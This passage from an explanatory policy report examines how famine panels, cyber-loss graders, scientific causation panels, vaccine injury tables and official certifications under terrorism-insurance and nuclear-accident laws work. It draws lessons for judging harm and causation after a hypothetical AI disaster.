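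In December 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, two other camps near El Fasher and parts of the Nuba Mountains. The day before the report came out, the government suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing it of unreliable reporting that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. Action Against Hunger explains that all partners, including the country's government, must reach a consensus before anyone declares a famine. Applied strictly, this rule would give every government a veto, but a breakdown in consensus is one of the grounds for convening the review committee, so a government that blocks agreement can trigger an independent review. In November 2025 the IPC found famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, a besieged town in South Kordofan.

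The government could still make measurement harder, and so could the Rapid Support Forces, who controlled many of the roads. The IPC cannot make anyone admit a survey team.

### When the funder objects

When a single government pays for the analysis, it can influence whether a finding stays published, as happened with FEWS NET. On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET published an alert that famine was unfolding in North Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly called the alert irresponsible because it relied on an outdated population estimate. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained in the area, while Israeli and UN estimates ranged from about 5,000 to 15,000. The US Agency for International Development, which funded FEWS NET, asked for the alert to be withdrawn, and FEWS NET withdrew it within days.

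Lew's objection to the numbers had merit. With 70,000 people in the area, the famine threshold would be 14 deaths a day, but with 10,000 it would be two. An error that large can make a forecast of deaths meaningless. But even if fewer people remained, they may not have had enough to eat, and FEWS NET could have left the alert up with a correction. Instead, the US agency that paid for the work decided what the public could read, while the US was Israel's main ally. A month later, the new Trump administration froze foreign aid and FEWS NET's website went offline.

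The IPC's committee did better on this test. In June 2024 it reviewed an earlier FEWS NET conclusion that famine was probably under way in northern Gaza, and declined to endorse it because the evidence was too uncertain. That is hard to reconcile with Israel's claim that the committee was determined to find a famine. The IPC also has several funders, so no single funder can close it as easily. Israel's threat to approach the donors suggests it saw funding as the IPC's weak point too.

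### What a famine finding does in law

A famine finding has no automatic legal effect. It neither obliges any government to send food nor makes anyone guilty of a crime. In resolution 2417, adopted in 2018, the Security Council asked the UN Secretary-General to report quickly when conflict creates a risk of famine, but the Council still decides how to respond. A prosecutor can bring a case without a famine, because using starvation of civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime whether or not the area passes the IPC's thresholds.

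Judges and prosecutors have used the IPC's work mainly to show how urgent a situation was. In March 2024, in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, the International Court of Justice cited an IPC report when it ordered Israel to let more aid into Gaza. The court observed that famine was "setting in". The IPC had only projected a famine, and three months later the committee said that the available evidence did not show one. A credible projection is enough for an interim order, so the later finding did not make the order wrong.

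The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court was less careful when he applied for arrest warrants against Israeli leaders in May 2024. He announced that famine was already present in parts of Gaza, although the committee had not confirmed one. The judges issued the warrants that November, partly for starvation as a method of warfare, which did not require them to find that there was a famine.

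South Africa's *Public Dossier Relating to the State of Israel's Exacerbated Acts of Starvation* also relies on the IPC, quoting its July 2025 alert that the worst-case scenario of famine was unfolding. The dossier presents one party's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

The committee called the Gaza famine "entirely man-made" but did not make a legal finding against anyone. On the day of the report, a press briefing by UN Geneva (2025) included a statement that the famine was the "direct result of actions taken by the Israeli Government". In Syria, a similar separation of findings from blame had got inspectors to the site, but Israel rejected the committee's measurements as well as the accusation.

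### Grading cyber attacks by their cost

The Cyber Monitoring Centre has an easier task, because it measures money and does not have to work in a war zone. The insurance industry developed and funds this non-profit body. Since February 2025 it has graded major cyber events in Britain from one to five, according to their financial cost and the share of organisations they affect. A technical committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, decides the grade. The centre generally considers only events that could cost more than £100 million.

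In April 2025 attackers disrupted two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. In June the centre graded the attacks as a single category 2 event that had cost between £270 million and £440 million. In September attackers shut down production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which also hurt its suppliers and dealers. The centre graded this as category 3 in October, with more than 5,000 organisations affected and an estimated cost of £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It warned that the figure depended on how soon production recovered.

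The centre took about two months to grade the retail attacks and seven weeks to grade the one on Jaguar Land Rover. That is faster than a court, but too slow for an emergency. The British government announced a guarantee for a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover nearly a month before the grade came out.

A similar panel could grade an AI disaster without deciding whether the developer was at fault. The centre's scale would hardly need to change, because an attack costs the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. But the retail case shows that even a panel that only measures losses has to attribute them to some extent. The centre combined the two attacks because one group had claimed both, they happened close together and the methods were similar. It left out an attack on the department store Harrods because it knew too little about the cause and impact. Before adding up the costs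 of several AI failures, a panel would have to establish that the same model or flaw caused them.

The scale also doesn't count deaths. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, contributed to at least one patient's death. Synnovis put its own costs at about £33 million, far below the centre's usual minimum. An attack that killed 50 patients could also fall below that minimum.

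The centre's funding from insurers is also a concern, because they could write its grades into their policies. If a higher category triggered a payment or an exclusion, the companies funding the centre would gain or lose money depending on its decisions. The IPC's practice of having outside experts check disputed findings would help, provided the insurers did not choose the experts.

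## Scientific panels that decide causation for courts

A court that awards damages has to decide what caused each claimant's injury, whereas the famine committee only rates the disaster. This is usually easy after a car crash. It is harder when thousands of people fall ill after drinking polluted water, because some of them would have fallen ill anyway and doctors can rarely tell from a tumour what caused it. American courts have sometimes passed part of the question to a panel of scientists, whose answer bound both sides in one case and only informed juries in another. For vaccine injury claims, Congress replaced the jury with specialist judges and a list of injuries.

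### Whether it can, and whether it did

General causation is whether a thing can cause a given kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused the harm in a particular case. Studies of British doctors in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. That is strong evidence that smoking can cause lung cancer, but it does not show what caused a particular smoker's cancer. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the scientific manual for US federal judges, says that deciding an individual's case from group studies is "beyond the limits of epidemiology". Courts still use group studies this way because they have to rule on individuals and often have no better evidence.

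Jurors struggle with both questions. They hear experts chosen and paid by the two sides, and few jurors can tell a good study from a bad one. Different juries can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product. In 1983 a jury in Washington awarded $750,000 to a girl with a deformed arm whose mother had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two years later, in a case brought by more than 800 families, a jury in Ohio decided that Bendectin did not cause birth defects.

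Judges also have difficulty applying evidence about groups to individuals. *Epidemiological evidence in law* describes how South Korea's Supreme Court dealt with diseases that have many causes. The court held that a link between an exposure and a disease across a group shows a higher risk, but does not necessarily mean that the exposure caused the disease. Some American judges have gone further and converted the size of the risk into a probability that the exposure caused a particular plaintiff's disease.

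### The arithmetic of a doubled risk

Their method starts from the relative risk, or RR, which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not. The probability of causation is then

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people develop a disease. If the relative risk (RR) is 1.5, 15 in every 10,000 exposed people develop it, so five of the 15 cases are extra. The formula, (RR − 1)/RR, gives 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent. If RR is 3, there are 30 cases, of which 20 are extra, and the formula gives 2/3, or 67 percent. At an RR of exactly 2 the result is 50 percent, so any higher RR meets the civil standard of "more likely than not".

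In 1982, a federal judge in California decided a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, after a swine flu vaccination. He concluded that a relative risk above two was enough to meet the claimant's burden of proof, according to Schachtman Law (2011), a defence lawyer's blog that quotes him. Other courts treat a doubled risk as only one piece of evidence.

Under a strict doubling rule, all 15 patients lose at an RR of 1.5, although five of them would have stayed healthy without the exposure. At an RR of 3, all 30 win, including ten who would have been ill anyway. Paying each patient a share of their damages equal to the probability that the exposure caused their illness would avoid these all-or-nothing outcomes, but Green and colleagues found that no court had adopted such a rule for toxic substances.

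Evidence about the individual can also change the probability that the exposure caused the disease. Suppose that genes cause half of the ordinary cases of a disease, and a test shows that the claimant lacks those genes. An RR of 1.5 means five extra cases for every ten background cases, which gives a probability of 33 percent. Ruling out genes removes five of the background cases, so the probability rises to 50 percent. Doctors who testify in these lawsuits rule out as many known causes as they can in this way. The method works badly for most birth defects, because their causes are largely unknown.

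A relative risk is also an average. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of about 1.5 comes from a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The formula gives 80 percent for the first group and 9 percent for the second. A claimant who cannot tell which group she belongs to gets 33 percent, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

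The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the deeper objection that the formula covers only extra cases, when an exposure can also bring forward a disease that the person would have developed later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two exposed people, A and B, each with an unexposed twin. The exposure kills A early, and A's twin dies later but before the study ends. B and B's twin both survive. With one death in each group, RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the exposure caused the only death among the exposed.

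Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that treating the two numbers as the same is one of the most common errors among expert witnesses, and that it has entered precedents and legislation. Schachtman Law replies that the burden of proof stays with the claimant, and that researchers who suspect a different pattern of risk can study the relevant subgroup. That is a fair point about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not make the formula correct. If the study is sound and the exposure protects nobody, the result is better read as a minimum probability of causation, so a low result does not show that the exposure probably didn't cause the harm.

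After a single AI catastrophe, investigators might be unable to calculate a relative risk, because they could not compare thousands of attacks with and without the model. But they might have more direct evidence. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, points out that the cause usually cannot be identified from one case, but makes an exception for ballistic evidence that matches a bullet to a gun. Investigators might be able to use a developer's logs to match an action to a model almost as well, although they could not tell from the logs what a criminal would have managed without the model.

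### Three epidemiologists and 69,030 neighbours

The fullest test of a binding panel concerned C8, also known as PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. C8 had contaminated the drinking water of six districts in West Virginia and Ohio. Residents sued in 2001, when nobody had good evidence of how C8 affected people at the levels in their water.

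The two sides agreed to let scientists settle that question instead of fighting about it in court. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes a $107 million settlement, which the parties reached in November 2004 and a West Virginia court approved in February 2005. DuPont would pay for water treatment and give the residents $70 million, and three epidemiologists would decide whether there was a "probable link" between C8 and any human disease. DuPont and the residents chose the epidemiologists jointly, according to Legal Newsline, and the West Virginia Record adds that they had to be independent of both sides. The three were Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland.

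The residents received much of their money through a health survey, which paid each person $150 for filling in a questionnaire and another $250 for giving blood. In 13 months 69,030 people enrolled, so the payments came to as much as $27.6 million. Few public health researchers could afford to match these payments, which probably explain the high turnout. The average level of C8 in the residents' blood was several times the national norm.

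The project also caught a serious calibration error at the first laboratory when a second laboratory rechecked some of the blood samples and got results about 30 percent different. Staff retested about 25,000 samples. In an ordinary lawsuit, each side's expert would have had a reason to defend whichever results helped that side.

A one-time survey cannot show whether the chemical or the disease came first, so the panel also did follow-up research. It interviewed 32,712 adults again and conducted 11 studies over five years, according to *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*. It announced its first probable link in December 2011 and its last findings in October 2012, more than seven and a half years after the court approved the settlement.

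The panel found six probable links:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia

The list of diseases without a probable link was much longer. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found no probable link with any other cancer it considered. In separate reports, the panel found no probable link with ordinary high blood pressure, coronary artery disease, or five other autoimmune diseases, including lupus and multiple sclerosis. *PFAS Environmental Pollution and Antioxidant Responses* lists further negative findings for liver disease, Parkinson's disease, asthma, common infections and learning disabilities.

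### What the answer bound

For the six linked diseases, DuPont had agreed not to dispute general causation, though it could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill. It also had to pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring (Holtcamp 2012, *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination*). Residents with any of the other diseases gave up their claims. The deal appealed to DuPont too, because the litigation would have ended if the panel had found no links.

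The test was fairly generous to the residents. Under the settlement, a probable link meant that a "connection" between C8 and a disease more likely than not existed among them, and lawyers then treated that as proof that C8 could cause the disease. But the residents bore the risk that a disease would be too rare to study in 69,000 people. If the panel found no link for that reason, a patient with the disease lost her claim, just as she would have if the panel had shown C8 to be harmless.

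About 3,500 people with diseases the panel had linked to C8 sued DuPont. The federal judge in Ohio who handled their cases ruled that DuPont could not argue that a resident had drunk too little C8 to be at risk, because the panel's findings covered everyone in the settlement. The trials were therefore mostly about whether C8 had caused the particular plaintiff's disease and about DuPont's conduct.

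| Date | Claimant | Disease | Jury award |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Carla Bartlett | Kidney cancer | $1.6 million |
| July 2016 | David Freeman | Testicular cancer | $5.6 million |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Kenneth Vigneron | Testicular cancer | $12.5 million |

DuPont blamed Bartlett's cancer on obesity, but the jury did not believe it. In February 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled about 3,550 claims for $670.7 million, an average of roughly $189,000 per claim.

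In a 2013 study, Steenland and two colleagues compared the quarter of residents with the highest exposure to the quarter with the lowest. The relative risk was 1.58 for kidney cancer and 3.17 for testicular cancer, so the formula gives 37 percent and 68 percent. A court that applied the doubling rule could have dismissed Bartlett's claim before a jury heard it. But the residents in the lowest quarter had drunk contaminated water too, so a comparison with people who had drunk none might have given higher relative risks.

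A binding answer also stays fixed when the science changes. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* argues that newer research casts doubt on the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease, and stresses that the panel's conclusions applied only to that community. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in 2023, although it considered the evidence from human cancers limited. Neither development reopens the settlement. People who needed money and a company that needed to know what it owed probably benefited more from a final answer than they would have from being free to keep arguing.

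### A table in place of a trial

Congress settled general causation in advance for vaccines. Lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, so in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, in which claimants file against the government and need not prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the programme. Since 1988 it has awarded about $5 billion on some 12,300 claims, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

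The programme relies on a table that lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, with a time limit for each. If a child has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, for example, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Some people will receive money for injuries that only coincided with a vaccination, but nobody has to pay experts to argue about causation. A claimant whose injury is not in the table has to prove causation with a medical theory, a logical sequence of events and plausible timing.

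Judges of the US Court of Federal Claims appoint special masters, who decide the claims without a jury. Special masters are lawyers, not scientists, but they hear this kind of evidence every year, so they can learn from one case to the next in a way that jurors can't.

The special masters faced their largest test from 2002, as more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, a condition not in the table. Instead of hearing thousands of cases separately, the special masters let the families' lawyers develop their best evidence in a few test cases. Three cases concerned the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in combination with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and three concerned thimerosal alone. Three special masters each took one case from each group. They considered more than 900 medical articles and rejected all six claims in 2009 and 2010.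 Appeals judges upheld the two decisions that reached them.

The decisions did not formally bind the other families, who could have brought better evidence, but hardly any had it. The three people worked separately and agreed in every case, which is reassuring, although they had heard much of the same testimony. They took about seven years to issue the first decisions, nearly as long as the C8 panel took to do its research from scratch.

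### When a politician controls the table

The political argument continued after the special masters' decisions. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, became health secretary in 2025, and the secretary can change the vaccine injury table by regulation. In July 2025 he called the programme "broken" and promised to fix it. That September he suggested adding symptoms commonly associated with autism to the table, according to The Defender's *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table* (2026). The Defender belongs to the group Kennedy founded, so it is more reliable about what he plans than about whether his plans have merit.

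In January 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises him on the vaccine injury programme. The Defender's *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program*, citing the news site STAT, reports that one of them asked why and learned that the secretary could remake the commission at his discretion. A group of lawyers later petitioned him to add more injuries to the programme's table. Unless he considers the petition frivolous, he must ask the commission for advice. Once it answers, or after 180 days, he must start the process of changing the table or publish his reasons for refusing.

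In October he launched a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, including a clinic at the National Institutes of Health and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. More reports could be useful, but each one shows only that someone fell ill after a vaccination. If officials used the number of reports as evidence for expanding the table, they would be assuming that the vaccine caused the illness because it came first.

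If Kennedy added autism symptoms to the table, special masters would have to presume a causal link that their colleagues had rejected after hearing the evidence. The government could still try to prove another cause in each case, but claimants file against the health secretary, so Kennedy's own department would decide how hard to resist. A table for AI harms would have the same weakness if one minister could rewrite it. Developers would lobby to remove entries, while their opponents pushed for more.

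### Advisers for the jury

In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a judge asked scientists for an opinion but let juries ignore it. Thousands of women claimed that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system or connective tissue. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth more than $4 billion, but it soon collapsed because there were too many claims. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1995. At the time, good studies of whether implants caused these diseases were only beginning to appear.

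Federal judges may appoint their own experts, though they rarely do. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge coordinating the federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four specialists in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. The panel reported at the end of 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases plaintiffs blamed on them. Lawyers for both sides questioned the members on video so that other courts could show the testimony to juries.

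Although the advice bound no one, it had a large effect because the women's lawyers knew every jury would hear from four scientists whom neither side had hired. But it came too late for the companies that had already settled or gone bankrupt. The women's lawyers also discovered that one member had financial ties to Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose subsidiary had made implants. Judge Pointer refused to discard the report. An expert committee of the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion in 1999, which suggests the conflict did not distort the result, but he could not have known that when he ruled.

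### Judges who screen the experts

Most American courts have no panel and rely on the judge to keep bad science away from the jury. The Supreme Court set the test in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, another case about Bendectin. A judge must check that an expert's testimony is relevant and rests on reliable methods. The court suggested asking whether the theory is testable, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method produces errors and whether other scientists generally accept it. The case went back to the appeals court, which excluded the family's experts, partly because none could show that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

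*Daubert* applies to both general and specific causation. The judge does not formally decide either kind, but a claimant whose only expert is excluded usually loses the case. *Toxic Torts* cites the complaint of Carl Cranor, a philosopher who writes about science in the courts, that plaintiffs have to "win twice", first before the judge and then before the jury. Checking the method first is reasonable, since a claimant has to prove her case anyway, but the judge who checks it often has no more scientific training than the jurors.

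The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025) helps judges by explaining the basics of each field and giving examples from past cases. But it can't replace a missing study, and two judges who have read the same chapter may still disagree about the same expert. The C8 settlement avoided such disagreements over general causation because the panel had already answered that question, so nobody needed to screen experts on it.

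### Delay, juries and the choice of members

There is reasonably good evidence that panels are better than juries at deciding general causation. The C8 researchers found the laboratory error and followed residents over time. Thousands of claimants got the same answer on each disease, whereas in the Bendectin cases the answer varied from jury to jury. Specific causation also depends on whether a witness is telling the truth about how long she lived in the district or how much she smoked, which jurors can judge well.

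The drawback was a wait of more than seven years, during which residents who were already ill could not sue over their diseases. Much of that time went into research that an AI panel might not need. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that scientists can't deliberately give people a suspected poison, so they have to observe people whom others have exposed. An AI panel could run the same version of a model on a copy of the affected system, hundreds of times if necessary. It could then determine within months whether the model was able to do the damage, if the developer had kept that version and was required to hand it over.

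The US Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for damages. The C8 residents gave up part of that right by staying in the settlement, and Congress avoided the problem for vaccines by making the government pay. A legislature could not rely on either precedent to impose a binding panel on a victim who is suing an AI company and has not consented to one. An advisory panel like Pointer's would be legally safer, and a jury could still reject its findings.

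Ordinary litigation can also stop a defendant from arguing a point again. In a 2020 trial over another resident's testicular cancer, the Ohio judge treated DuPont's negligence as settled by the three earlier verdicts, although DuPont had agreed to be bound only by the panel. The jury awarded the patient $40 million. An appeals court upheld the outcome in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, although Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the case raised serious doubts about fairness.

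The choice of members may be the hardest part to copy. DuPont and the residents could each veto any of the epidemiologists, and they chose them while both sides could still hope to win. After an AI disaster, a developer that had already read its own logs would know roughly what a panel would find, and could delay the process by disputing every name. Many people who understand frontier models have also worked for a developer, taken its research money or campaigned against it. A court or regulator would do better to agree on a list of acceptable experts with developers and victims' groups before anyone knows whose model will be involved.

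## Certification by officials: terrorism insurance and nuclear accidents

Two American laws let officials decide, without a jury or a panel of scientists, that a disaster belongs in a special legal category, though officials have never done so under either law. The Treasury Secretary can certify an "act of terrorism", which allows insurers to recover part of their losses from the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which removes some legal defences from whoever has to pay for the damage.

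### What the Treasury Secretary certifies

Insurers lost tens of billions of dollars in the attacks of September 2001 and then largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which makes insurers offer the cover to businesses and promises them federal help after a very large attack. The law's text, reprinted in the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), sets these conditions for a certificate:

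- The act was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
- It caused damage in the United States, or to an American airliner, ship or diplomatic mission.
- One or more individuals committed it to coerce the American public or government.
- It caused more than $5 million in insured losses.

The Secretary has to consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security but can't delegate the decision. A decision either way is final, and no court may review it.

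The $5 million includes losses covered by commercial property insurance and workers' compensation, but not by life or health insurance. A gunman could therefore kill dozens of people in a public square without causing enough of these losses for the attack to be certified.

After officials certify an attack, the federal government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest. Suppose an attack causes $700 million in insured losses, all covered by one insurer with $1 billion in such premiums. The insurer pays the first $200 million and 20 percent of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government pays $400 million. Without a certificate, the insurer would pay the full $700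 million.

Certification also affects people who never deal with the Treasury. Many businesses decline terrorism cover, and their policies often exclude damage from a *certified* act. The U.S. Treasury Department's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015) notes that certification may reduce what these businesses can claim. Certification also moves lawsuits over deaths, injuries and property damage into a special federal procedure.

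### Boston: no certificate and no answer

On 15 April 2013 two brothers set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror the next day, and a jury later convicted the surviving brother, but the Treasury Secretary never certified the bombing as an act of terrorism.

Boston businesses made the first claims on federally backed terrorism insurance since Congress created it, but insurers did not pay, according to the local broadcaster WGBH. What a business could recover depended on the wording of its policy. The table shows the usual position, based on *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

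| Policy | If certified | If not certified |
|---|---|---|
| General policy that includes terrorism cover | Pays | Usually pays, as for other damage |
| General policy that excludes certified terrorism | Does not pay | Usually pays, as for other damage |
| Separate policy for certified terrorism only | Pays | Does not pay |
| Separate policy for any terrorism | Pays | Pays |

Certification would thus have helped some victims and hurt others. Eamon Kelly, a Chicago lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing*, thought the lack of it was "a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses". But nobody could be sure that the attack would stay uncertified. In September 2014, seventeen months after the attack, a Treasury spokesperson said only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon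 Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023). Jon Cowen, a Boston lawyer, pointed out in Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) that this might simply mean that the Secretary had not decided yet.

The likely reason was that the insured losses were too small. Estimates ranged from $1.9 million to about $2.5 million, at most half the legal minimum. GAO later gave this as the reason, citing a figure of $2.1 million from Massachusetts officials. But the Treasury did not announce the reason at the time, so people guessed. An early article in the National Law Review suggested that the bombers' unclear motives might prevent certification. Years later, some insurers still did not know whether the attack had gone uncertified because of the size of the losses or the bombers' intent.

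The Treasury had reviewed the bombing internally without telling anyone, and its rules still allow that. It must publish a notice within 30 days of starting a formal review, but it can finish an internal review and never start a formal one. All five insurers that GAO interviewed wanted better communication. They worried about paying claims they did not owe or breaking state laws by paying late.

### Deadlines and the 2026 renewal

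An association of corporate risk managers complained that the Boston bombing had left "many policyholders in limbo" and asked for a deadline of 60 to 90 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015). Most of the comments that the U.S. Treasury Department received that year also supported a time limit. The department refused to set one, because the Secretary might have to wait for a criminal investigation and because insured losses can take months or years to become clear. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the Secretary needs to know only whether losses exceed $5 million, and that would be obvious within days of a very large attack.

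The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 no attack had been certified and the federal government had made no payments under the law, while insurers had collected an estimated $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003. The law expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June to renew it until 2034, and the Senate passed its own renewal in September. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby, expected them to do so by the end of the year, according to its page *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*.

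The Senate would leave the certification rules unchanged. The House would raise the minimum loss to $10 million starting in 2029 (the original bill had $25 million) and give the Secretary 90 days after publishing a notice to certify an act. If the Secretary missed that deadline, nobody could ever certify the act.

The House version would not have helped Boston's businesses much. The 90 days start only when the Secretary publishes a notice. The bill sets no date for starting the review that leads to the notice, so a Secretary could avoid deciding by not starting it. The deadline could also do harm after a cyber attack if investigators needed more than 90 days to identify the attacker and establish a motive.

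### Pool Re: a deadline and an appeal

Britain's terrorism scheme gives an official much less room to stay silent. In 1993, after Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombings in London, insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual company that insures them against terrorism losses. It collects premiums in advance, and the Treasury lends it money only if its own funds run out. The Treasury certifies whether an event was an act of terrorism.

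According to GAO, the Treasury has 21 days to decide whether to issue a certificate after Pool Re requests a formal review. The limit was ten days until 2015, when officials extended it to give the police more time. If the Treasury refuses, a tribunal can hear an appeal. The possibility of an appeal gives officials a reason to record why they refused, even if nobody appeals.

Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, most of it for IRA bombs in the 1990s. British officials have therefore certified attacks, while American officials have not. This is weak evidence that the right of appeal made British officials more willing to certify, because Britain suffered several huge bombings of commercial districts in those years, and Pool Re's own reserves covered the claims, so certifying them cost the Treasury little.

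The American bar on review makes sense for certificates that have been issued. If a court could cancel one two years later, insurers might have to recover money that businesses had already spent on rebuilding. Refusals do not create this problem, so the British arrangement, which allows appeals against them, seems better.

### What counts as extraordinary

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to help private companies build nuclear reactors. It makes each operator buy insurance, makes all operators contribute after a large accident and caps what they pay in total. Victims were still supposed to sue under ordinary state law, which might require them to prove that the operator was negligent. In 1966 Congress added a remedy for the worst accidents. If the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, defendants give up these defences:

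- that they were not at fault
- that the victim was partly to blame
- that they are immune as a charity or a public body
- that the victim sued too late, if she sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause

After a declaration, victims do not have to prove fault, but they still have to prove that they were injured and that the accident caused their injury. Specific causation is usually harder to prove than fault after exposure to radiation.

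Under the NRC's rules, an accident must pass two tests to count as "extraordinary". It passes the radiation test if anyone outside the plant received, or could have received, a dose above 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body, 30 rem to the thyroid or 60 rem to the skin. It also passes this test if at least 100 square metres of land outside the plant is heavily contaminated.

The damage test is met if five or more people outside the plant die or go to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of radiation injury. It is also met by damage of $2.5 million to one person or $5 million in total, or by damage of at least $5,000 to each of 50 people if the total reaches $1 million. These amounts can include the cost of sensible precautions such as evacuation.

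As with terrorism, the decision is final, and no court can review it.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Radioactive gas escaped, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children living nearby to leave. Many thousands of others left too.

A few months later, the NRC took up the question without waiting for a petition. Its notice described the accident as the most serious yet at a licensed American plant and mentioned that people were already suing. In April 1980 the commissioners voted 5–0 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The NRC's *Determination* (1980) rests on the radiation test. Government scientists had estimated that a person at the edge of the site could have received at most about 0.1 rem, one two-hundredth of the whole-body threshold.

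Some residents disputed that estimate because they remembered a metallic taste, nausea or hair loss and suspected that the instruments had missed a dense plume. But the true dose would have had to be 200 times higher than the estimate to change the decision.

The accident seems to have come much closer to meeting the damage test. In 1981 the plant's owners and their insurers agreed to a $20 million fund for the economic losses of people and businesses within 25 miles, and another $5 million for public health. The settlement does not prove how much damage there was, and it covered losses that might not have counted toward the test. Still, it suggests that the accident may have passed the test's $5 million threshold while falling far short on radiation, since evacuating a city is expensive even if nobody receives a dangerous dose.

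In 1979 the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC on behalf of five residents of nearby Middletown, asking it to declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and to change its rules. The NRC treated the first request as a public comment and did not finally answer the petition until 2000. It then voted to deny the petition and to withdraw new criteria it had proposed in 1985 but never adopted (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000). One commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, wrote that Congress had wanted a standard that reflected "a truly 'extraordinary' event". Another called the delay unacceptable and wanted to apologise for it.

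Public Citizen titled its press release *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). The headline used the legal term accurately, but a reader would have thought it meant that the government considered the meltdown minor, much as the public misread the finding on genocide in Darfur.

### What the refusal did to the lawsuits

People could still sue, and more than 2,000 did so over their health. The refusal first affected which court would hear their cases. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that, without an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, these cases did not belong in federal court. Congress changed the law in 1988 to let federal courts hear cases about any nuclear incident, including cases already under way.

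The lack of a declaration also affected what the residents had to prove. In 1995 the appeals court ruled that they had to show the plant had released more radiation than federal limits allowed at its boundary. A declaration would have spared them this, because the owners could not then have argued that they had done nothing wrong.

But the residents lost mainly on causation. Judge Sylvia Rambo heard the evidence for ten test plaintiffs and excluded most of their experts' testimony. In 1996 she dismissed all the claims because there was too little evidence that anyone had received a dose large enough to cause their illness. In 1999 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for the ten test plaintiffs. It revived the other residents' claims because they had not agreed to be bound by the test cases, but those claims also failed, and the last litigation ended in 2003. A declaration would not have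 supplied the missing evidence about doses.

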